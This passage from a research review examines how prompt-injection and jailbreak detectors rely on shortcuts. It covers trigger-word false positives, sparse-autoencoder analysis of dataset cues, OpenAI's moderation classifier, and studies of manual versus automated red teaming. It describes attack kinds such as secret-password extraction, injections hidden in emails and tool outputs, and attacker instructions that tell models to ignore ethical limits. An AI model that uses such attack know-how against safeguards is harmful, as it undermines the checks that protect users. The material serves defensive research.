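The retraining supports the trigger-word explanation, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test sentences from the same instructions, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the style of its harmless sentences. On a set of difficult harmless texts from another benchmark, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 91.2%. Adding 1,000 sentences built around unflagged words would have shown how much of the gain came from the trigger words.

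Some newer guard models still react to the number of trigger words, though far less. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, which is only four of 113 sentences. Both are general guard models, like Llama Guard 3, so their low rates don't show that specialised detectors have improved.

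Inserting a word into an existing prompt gives a cleaner test than writing new sentences that contain the word. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) added a single trigger token to prompts for language models trained to resist prompt injection, which increased false refusals by up to 50%.

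## Internal features and dataset shortcuts in prompt-attack detectors

Rewriting prompts can show that a probe relies on phrasing, but it tests only the cues that somebody thinks to change. Researchers can also look for shortcuts inside the probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, so anyone with the weights can see which activations count towards a flag, but single activations are hard to interpret. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn activations into features with readable descriptions, then looked for features that identified datasets instead of attacks.

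### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few fixed patterns. The SAE that Fomin used on Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 patterns to describe each token's 4,096 activations, and it uses about 47 patterns on an average token. The strength of a pattern on a given token is called a feature. The calculation has two steps:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

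The first line turns the activations x into features z, and the function σ sets weak features to zero. The second line computes x̂, an approximate copy of the activations, from the features. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ until x̂ is close to x while most features stay at zero. A feature that rarely fires is more likely to represent something specific than one that is always active.

An SAE learns its features without labels for what they mean. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a description, which can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature fired on the phrase "living room" in English but not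 on the French translation.

Many features respond to format rather than meaning. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, trained an SAE on 1,500 harmful prompts and found 473 meaningfully active features. Of these, 339 fired mainly on common words, punctuation or boilerplate, such as a fixed opening phrase they had put in every prompt. Their SAE used activations from the model's first block, where simple features are common. Someone looking for shortcuts would start with these 339 features, although they would be of little use for understanding harmful requests.

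An SAE can also miss features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder, but searching an SAE's features will not find a cue that the SAE missed.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. About 47% are malicious, meaning they are harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections or attempts to make a language model reveal a secret password. Fomin merged two datasets of password attacks for the main test, leaving 17. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For prompts from those eleven, a probe can get every label right by identifying the dataset, without detecting any features of an attack.

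The usual test for such a probe is cross-validation. It mixes the prompts from all the datasets, divides them into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

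Fomin measured the results with AUC, another name for AUROC.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports the gap as 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model imply slightly more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and in 8.8% when a dataset was left out, 22 times the rate.

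The gap varies greatly between datasets. The next table gives the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B for the six datasets that have an official test set. The two columns use different prompts from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
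| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row shows a failure that would matter to a company using a probe to guard an email assistant. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. One likely reason is that two other datasets hide attacks in emails, so without Enron, most of the emails in the training data contained attacks. Fomin did not test this explanation. The training data for HaloGuard's early version had a similar gap, with other languages appearing only in harmful prompts.

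Probe results on one model did not reliably predict results on another. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of these attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Other reasons for a drop

A lower score on an unfamiliar dataset doesn't prove that the probe was using shortcuts, because that dataset may contain a kind of attack that the others lack. For example, all the password attacks come from Mosscap, so a probe trained without it never learns that asking for a password is an attack. The probe could miss some password attacks for that reason alone.

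Fomin's results show how much related training data matters. The benchmark has two datasets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, but 44.6% when both were left out.

Some of the drop may also come from comparing scores on different scales. The main AUC pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 can be high for one probe and low for another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on a third. But scale can't explain the whole drop, because the AUC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655, for BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code.

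A probe's detection rate also depends on which token it reads. Fomin's main probe reads the activations at the end of the user's message. Reading them four tokens later, just before the model responds, raised the detection rate on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, from 71.4% to 29.1%. The training datasets were the same both times, so the difference comes from where the model stores the relevant information.

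Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how badly a detector does on new sources but doesn't identify the cause. Fomin used SAE features to look for it.

### Retention scores

If a feature is a genuine sign of an attack, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing. Fomin trained one probe on the SAE features of all 18 datasets, and then a further probe for each dataset left out. The retention of feature j is the smallest share of its weight that survives:

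r(j) = minimum over all datasets i of [weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full probe. Leaving out a single dataset usually hardly changes the weight, but leaving out one particular dataset reduces it to 0.024. The retention is 0.024 / 0.8 = 0.03, so 97% of the weight depended on that dataset.

Retention can also correct the explanation of a single decision. If the same feature has a strength of 2 on a prompt, it adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the prompt's score and may look like one of the main reasons for the flag. Fomin multiplies each feature's contribution by its retention, which reduces this contribution to 1.6 × 0.03 = 0.048.

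For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin examined the 50 features with the largest weights and counted those with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts.

| | Fires less than 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts | Fires at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 6 |
| Stable | 13 | 23 |

Fourteen of the 50 features (28%) counted as shortcuts. A simpler check would compare how often each feature fires on malicious and harmless prompts and flag those with similar rates. It would miss six of the 14, because they fire much more often on malicious prompts. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

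Both counts depend on the thresholds Fomin chose. The share of shortcuts is 14% if the retention threshold is 0.3 and 56% if it is 0.7. If the simple check required a feature to fire twice as often on malicious prompts, instead of 1.5 times as often, it would miss only one of the 14 shortcuts.

A feature can also have low retention and still be a valid sign of an attack. For example, a feature that responds to requests for a secret password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because it helps the probe classify hardly any other prompts in the collection. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset, and some of these may be valid signs of password attacks.

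Fomin also trained a classifier on the SAE features to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The features therefore contain information about the dataset, but this result doesn't show that the attack detector relied on it. The naive Bayes comparison by Wang, Wei and colleagues has the same limitation.

### Removing the suspected shortcuts

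Fomin then removed the 14 features. If they had caused the poor results on unfamiliar datasets, the results should have improved, but the average AUC over the mixed datasets fell slightly, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin's explanation is that the features are redundant, with others carrying the same information. Suppose a probe flags any text that scores above 1.5, and five features respond to different parts of an email: the subject line, greeting, signature, line breaks and company names. Each adds 0.6, so a harmless email with all five scores 3.0. Removing the greeting feature, which contributed to the error, lowers the score only to 2.4, so the probe still flags the email.

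That explanation is reasonable, but the small change fits others equally well. The 14 features may never have caused many errors, or they may have caused errors on some datasets and prevented them on others. Removing them raised AUC by 2.8 points on Deepset and lowered it by 2.4 on Jayavibhav, which suggests that at least some of the effects cancelled out.

Fomin also analysed a different probe from the one whose AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which reads raw activations from the last layer. The 14 features belong to a probe that reads SAE features from an earlier layer and scored only 0.838 in the main test with datasets left out. Even a complete account of its errors might not apply to the better probe.

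A broader intervention on the raw activations did change accuracy. Fomin removed the 16 directions (weighted combinations of activations) that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy on single datasets changed far more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify datasets evidently also help to identify attacks, so removing them fixes some errors and creates others.

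Six other remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, also failed to close the gap. Removing 22 suspected shortcuts on Gemma-3-27B helped most, raising accuracy by 0.7 points.

### Describing a cue and showing that it causes errors

Explanations of single decisions need the same caution. Fomin lists the ten largest contributions to the SAE probe's score for one roleplay jailbreak, which the probe correctly flagged with a probability of 0.896. The descriptions sound convincing at first (the top one is "toxic roleplay"), but the list omits the negative contributions that nearly cancelled these ten. The ten add up to about 60, while a probability of 0.896 corresponds to a total score of only 2.2, so the other features and the probe's constant must have subtracted a net total of more than 57.

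Three of the ten feature descriptions mention foreign languages, encodings or garbled characters, yet the prompt is in ordinary English. One of these three features made the third-largest contribution. Either the descriptions are wrong or the features respond to something in the prompt that a reader doesn't see.

Multiplying by retention changed which 20 features ranked as most important in 98.1% of 1,000 explanations. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and those that replaced them averaged 0.990. Multiplying by retention almost automatically favors high-retention features, so this result doesn't show that the new explanations are more accurate. Fomin leaves human evaluation to later work.

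A cue can be present in a text, show up in the activations and have a large weight in the probe without causing the probe's mistakes. Establishing that it causes them requires changing only that cue and counting how many errors disappear. Researchers can do this by rewriting the text in a controlled way or by removing features from the activations. Fomin's removal experiment had a negative result, so the SAE analysis provides only a list of possible causes. Held-out testing revealed the drop in performance, and anyone with the datasets can repeat that test without an SAE.

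### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features help to detect harmful intent. They trained probes on harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, using the language model Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some prompts and put some harmful texts inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words. They tested the probes on other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that the probes had not seen.

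A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC above 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, and a probe on a single feature could not fit even the training data. The researchers had expected probes with only a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data because such probes would not rely on accidental cues.

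The SAE's loss of information caused part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUROC 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations. Training the SAE further on chat data narrowed the gap only to 0.039.

The SAE was more useful for inspecting the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. They removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. The researchers say they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes. Their careful data preparation may also help explain why their probe did so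 much better than those of Wang, Wei and colleagues.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed that the experiment exposed a weakness of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few understandable concepts need not generalise better than one that uses all the available information. He thought a fairer test would be to have people read the features and exclude the misleading ones.

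Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar. They chose three tasks where probes with eight SAE features did badly on altered data, and had a language model rank the features by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the original drop, so the researchers concluded that accidental cues were not the main problem. Some relevant features failed on the new data. A living room feature, for example, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French.

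Their main experiment covered 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to detecting machine-written text. SAE probes beat the best simple probe on only 2.2% of them, and gave no advantage on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. But Fomin's SAE probe on Gemma-3-27B was 7.9 points more accurate than the raw probe on left-out datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the methods as tools for finding faults in data. In the task of distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing, one SAE feature had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. To look for the same shortcut without an SAE, the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored highest on punctuation.

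They found something similar with wrong gold labels. In CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists labelled as grammatical or not, one SAE feature fired on many clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". An ordinary probe picked out such sentences too. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the SAE feature still agreed with the language models considerably more often than the ordinary probe did.

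An SAE can also separate several cues in the same data, whereas an ordinary probe combines them into one score. But training an SAE takes a lot of compute. If a suitable one already exists, reading its top features can quickly suggest what might be wrong with a dataset. If not, reading the texts that a probe scores highest is an easy way to start.

### Faults in safety training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used SAE features to find bad examples and then tested the effect of removing them. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and so guide its training. Their training data consisted of about 102,000 pairs of responses, with a label for the one that annotators preferred, usually the safer one. For each feature, they compared its total activity on preferred and rejected responses:

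s = (preferred − rejected) / (preferred + rejected + C)

The constant C, an average over all features, prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o reviewed the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and the researchers kept 32 that it labelled highly relevant to safety. They then ranked the pairs by how clearly these features favoured the preferred response.

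The pairs at the bottom of the ranking contradicted the general pattern and were the most likely to have wrong labels. When the researchers trained a new reward model without some of these pairs, it did better on a safety benchmark. When they reversed the labels of some pairs at the top, the new model did much worse on safety and about as well on ordinary chat. These experiments go further than Fomin's ranking of features because they show that the selected examples affected the model. They don't show that every deleted label was wrong, since some of the pairs may have been hard cases on which reasonable annotators disagree.

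GPT-4o described the top feature as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but its score of +0.59 means it was more active on the preferred responses. Perhaps safe responses often name the harm they refuse to assist with. The ranking can work even if the description is misleading, because it treats the feature as a sign of safety either way.

SAE features have also revealed a length shortcut in safety data. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined Anthropic's published preference data for training helpful and harmless models, and found that rejected responses tended to be longer than preferred ones. A model trained on these pairs could learn to treat length as a sign of harm. Counting words would also have revealed the difference, but only if someone had thought to check length.

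### Reading neurons without an SAE

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether SAEs are needed at all. The case for them rests on the belief that a single neuron, one of the units inside a layer, mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for this. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of them have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

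The essay calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes over 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still unexplained.

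Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found partial support for Cammarata in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires in connection with two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

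Readable neurons would let researchers inspect a detector without the information loss that Smith and colleagues measured, but so far they have not made better detectors. In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

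There may also be too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

Redundancy would remain a problem even if every neuron had a clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. If detectors store their shortcuts in the same way, a researcher could correctly interpret every neuron involved, switch off the most suspicious ones and still see no change in the errors.

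## Comparisons of methods on the same target

Most of the studies described so far relied on one main method, so they can't show whether another would have found the same failures in the same classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's developers applied several methods to a single classifier, which they built to moderate the text going into and out of the company's language models.

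### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the user prompts the developers sampled, and hateful threats in 0.017%. Because harmful prompts were so rare, the developers used active learning, in which the classifier helps choose which texts people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of live traffic. Software then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

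In a three-round experiment, the developers scored 500,000 texts per round and chose about 2,000 for labelling. Active learning raised the share of self-harm among the chosen texts from 0.09% to 1.85%. The classifier also improved more in every category than one trained on randomly chosen texts.

The new texts were useful for training, but the paper doesn't sort them into failure modes. Active learning also selects mainly texts that the classifier already scores as possibly harmful. A threat that the classifier confidently scored as harmless could reach the labellers only through the random picks, which would almost never include one because threats are so rare.

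To see which words the classifier relied on, the developers had software delete parts of flagged training texts until the score fell below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. The developers compared the remaining text with keyword lists and other companies' moderation services, and concluded that about 97% of it was unsafe. They read the other 3% themselves and found three problems. Punctuation such as full stops raised the score, the classifier seemed to have memorised some training texts, and it handled typos and spaced-out words badly.

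The 97% figure may be too high, because other services can share trigger words. In their 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in all five commercial services. Agreement between services is therefore weak evidence that a word is a good sign of harm.

The classifier sometimes flagged the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, possibly because the developers had used cases from HateCheck, a test suite meant to expose trigger words, as training data. Of the 21 training examples with that phrase, 17 were hateful.

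Before each release, OpenAI's staff also looked for failures by hand. They found that the "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Words such as "black" raised it too, even in "I hate black cats!"

| Method | Texts examined | What it turned up | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Live traffic | Rare harmful texts, but no named failure modes | Label them and retrain |
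| Deleting words | Flagged training texts | Reliance on punctuation, memorised texts, trouble with typos | Partial fixes |
| Human red teaming | Texts written by staff | High hate scores for "#" and for words such as "black" | Template sentences and a different mix of training data |
| Training two models on separate halves of the data | Training texts | Probable labelling mistakes | Check a sample, then relabel if over 30% are wrong |

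The word-deleting software and the red teamers both found that the classifier overreacted to symbols and to words for groups of people. Markov and colleagues don't report how long either method took, so the paper doesn't show which was more efficient. The red teamers also worked last, so developers may already have fixed some failures that the red teamers would otherwise have found.

To correct the reaction to group names, the developers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. They added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data, which raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The area also rose in six of the other seven categories, but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for graphic violence. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic then raised the area for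 hate to 0.843.

These scores are now only of historical interest. They didn't show that the fixes had removed the failures the red teamers found, because the paper gives no error rates for "#" or "black" before and after the fixes. The developers acknowledge that "gay" could still raise the hate score and that "her" could still raise the sexual content score.

### Manual and automated attacks on Crucible

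*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on a much larger scale, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. The challenges ran on Crucible, a free platform developed by the researchers' employer, Dreadnode. In many of the challenges, users tried to make a language model reveal a secret. The target was the model with all its defences, not a safety classifier on its own.

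Users who automated at least part of their attack solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation was rare, used in 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs. In 187 of those 347 pairs, the user also made manual attempts, and the success rate was 63.1%. The rate was 76.9% when the attack was fully automated.

Users chose their own challenges and methods, so the gap could have causes other than the method. A rough calculation from the results for individual challenges suggests that manual users would still have solved only about 48% if they had been spread over the challenges in the same proportions as automated users. The choice of challenge therefore doesn't explain the gap, although excluding two challenges that nobody solved by hand reduces it from 22 points to about 17.

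Differences between the users are harder to rule out. People who can write a script to attack a language model are probably more experienced than average, and they may also be more persistent. Someone who got stuck, wrote a script and then succeeded counts as an automated success, while someone who got stuck and gave up counts as a manual failure.

The researchers had no record of who was using a script, so they classified sessions as automated or manual based on behaviour, including the number and timing of requests. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Automated sessions may have had a higher success rate partly because they included more attempts.

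Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation works best when a challenge requires systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes do better when it requires creative reasoning. Automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges. The other five had only about 2 to 15 automated users each, so chance could explain those results.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. This gap may partly reflect which challenges people chose to automate, since someone who can solve a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script. The paper says that automation excels at methodical search, but people solved its own example of a systematic challenge 6.7 times faster by hand.

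*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can defeat twelve published defences. It explains that human and automated results are hard to compare because people vary widely in skill and their attempts cost far more than automated ones.

### How instructions affect red teaming

The results of red teaming also depend on what the organisers ask for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods, and found that the instructions given to people usually differed in several ways from those given to software.

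| | Instructions for people | Instructions for software |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The goal of the exercise | A role, such as an expert red teamer |
| Limits | Actions to avoid | Often an order to ignore legal and ethical limits |
| Subject | Often a particular field | Usually harm in general |
| Length | Usually long | From one line to over 500 words |
| Judging | Usually after the attempt | Often a score after each attempt, to guide the next |

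The researchers then tested how much the wording of instructions matters, using only automated attacks. A language model adapted five sets of instructions written for people to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, for example, the broad version named only that category, the narrower version named loss of life, and the specific version added one particular danger. A language model used each set to write 100 attacks, which an automated search refined against five target models, including the attacking model. A different model judged the responses.

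The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |

More specific instructions made attacks less successful for two kinds of harm, but the most specific ones worked best for psychological harm. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) and less often when they defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without). Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. The main patterns were the same when a more advanced model was the attacker or the target.

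The evidence for some of these effects is weaker than the total of 20,812 usable responses might suggest. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended only on which of the five originals they came from, so other differences between the originals could explain the effects attributed to examples and definitions. Length varied among just 45 texts. By the study's measure, the instructions, the kind of harm and the target model together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

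The simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different failure modes they revealed. Still, instructions affect where red teamers look. Anthropic's bug bounty, for instance, paid for finding ways past its classifiers but not for finding harmless requests that they blocked. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least a description of them, with the results. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an exercise found few failures of some kind because they were rare or because nobody was asked to look for them.

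### Tests suggested by a language model and selected by people

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, a tool that divides the work between a person and a language model, GPT-3. The person starts with a few sentences on a topic, and GPT-3 writes many similar ones. AdaTest runs them through the target model and ranks them by how close they came to causing an error. The person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. GPT-3 uses these as examples for its next suggestions.

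In automated search, GPT-3 generates examples and a person checks them. One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly labelled negative. A few rounds later, the classifier labelled "I didn't think the eggs were very good" positive with 94% confidence.

Ten people with experience in machine learning compared AdaTest with CheckList, an earlier tool for writing test cases from templates. They had eight minutes for each task and used the tools in random order. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. This is a fairer comparison than the one on Crucible because people used both tools on the same targets for the same amount of time. But the targets were a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2's text completion, not safety classifiers.

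A second study did test a safety classifier, Perspective API. The 24 participants, half progressive and half conservative, had no technical background. They looked for harmless political statements that the API would flag as toxic. For each side's opinions, they spent five minutes writing their own statements with instant feedback and then ten minutes using AdaTest.

Participants found about ten times as many false positives per minute with AdaTest as without it. Practice may explain part of this, since they always used AdaTest second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could have increased the rate by a factor of at most 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold advantage. The study can't show whether AdaTest also helps people find false negatives, because nobody looked for toxic statements that the API missed.

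Six other people judged whether they might reasonably post the statements from their own political side. Statements passed about twice as often when the original tester shared that political view as when the tester was only imagining it. AdaTest made test sentences easier to produce, but the testers still needed to know the people they were writing for.

Both studies counted failing sentences, not failure modes. AdaTest looks for more sentences like those that have already failed, so a tenfold increase in failing sentences does not necessarily mean a tenfold increase in failure modes.

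Ribeiro and Lundberg also used the failing sentences to retrain models, though not Perspective API. The first round of retraining often created a new shortcut. After learning that neutral statements about immigration should not count as negative, one sentiment model also labelled strong opinions about immigration as neutral. Another round of testing revealed the mistake, and further training corrected it. Li and Liu had a similar problem with InjecGuard when adding new attacks to its training data increased false positives.

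*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* describes AdaTest++, a later version of AdaTest that gives people more control over the suggestions. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six experts on algorithmic harm test a sentiment classifier and turned the experts' strategies into reusable requests to the language model. Users can also write their own requests, see their topics as a tree, and mark a test as "not sure" when the right answer is unclear.

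Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment classifier from Microsoft's Azure service and found an average of 28 failures. The other three tested a question-answering bot based on GPT-3 and found an average of 20. Neither target was a safety classifier. The sentiment classifier rated "He was born into a poor family" as negative and the same sentence about a wealthy family as positive. The bot's answers included made-up restaurants and a statement that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round.

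The language model wrote about 80% of the failing tests for the sentiment classifier and nearly two thirds of those for the bot. But it is hard to say whether a person or the model discovered a particular failure mode. One participant saw a child's maths book and tried arithmetic questions. Another noticed from the results that the bot sometimes answered by repeating the question, and created a topic to look for more cases.

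The participants created 27 topics, only two of which overlapped, so more testers would probably have found more failures. The study doesn't show whether AdaTest++ is better than the original AdaTest, because no participant used the original.

### The argument over automating red teaming

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation should help human red teamers, not replace them. They suggest that software could introduce new red teamers to disturbing material gradually, or write variations on experts' prompts. They also argue that humans need to stay in control because humans can adapt to local circumstances, while large automated tests tend to reuse the same general attacks.

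Their main evidence comes from content moderation. Companies automated it to handle more posts at lower cost, but the software removed harmless pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Moderators also faced pressure to work faster without getting more support. The comparison is a reasonable warning about working conditions, but it is weaker evidence about finding failures, because the mistakes were made by moderation systems, not by software that tests them.

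One argument for automation is that it can save time and money. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that human red teaming requires more of both than smaller organisations may have. Its results also become outdated when the system changes, whereas software can repeat the same tests on every new version. In 2022, OpenAI's moderation team had already described its practice of having staff test each new version by hand as impossible to scale.

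Automation should also become more useful as language models improve. In the study of instructions, a more advanced attacker had a higher success rate against the same models. However, the lower cost of automated attempts matters less if people still have to check all the results.

Automation can also spare people from reading disturbing material, but only if software judges the results too, and automated judges make mistakes. Feffer and colleagues used software for both the attacks and the judging, but still read descriptions of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the responses.

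OpenAI combines the two approaches. Human testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards, including for images that could spread misinformation. GPT-4 then used their prompts to write a larger set of tests, and a classifier checked whether the system refused the requests or made them safe. Human testers of GPT-4o also found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI developed automated tests for this.

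There is little direct evidence on whether manual error analysis or automated search finds more failure modes for the same money. Researchers could compare them by giving the same version of a classifier and equal budgets to a manual team, an automated search and a team that combines the two. Reviewers who didn't know where each failure came from could then group the failures into modes and count how many each approach had found.

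The reviewers would need to understand the subject. Almost anyone can tell that a remark about black cats isn't hate speech, but it takes an expert to judge whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon. Ahmad and colleagues expect human red teamers to need more specialised knowledge as models become more capable.
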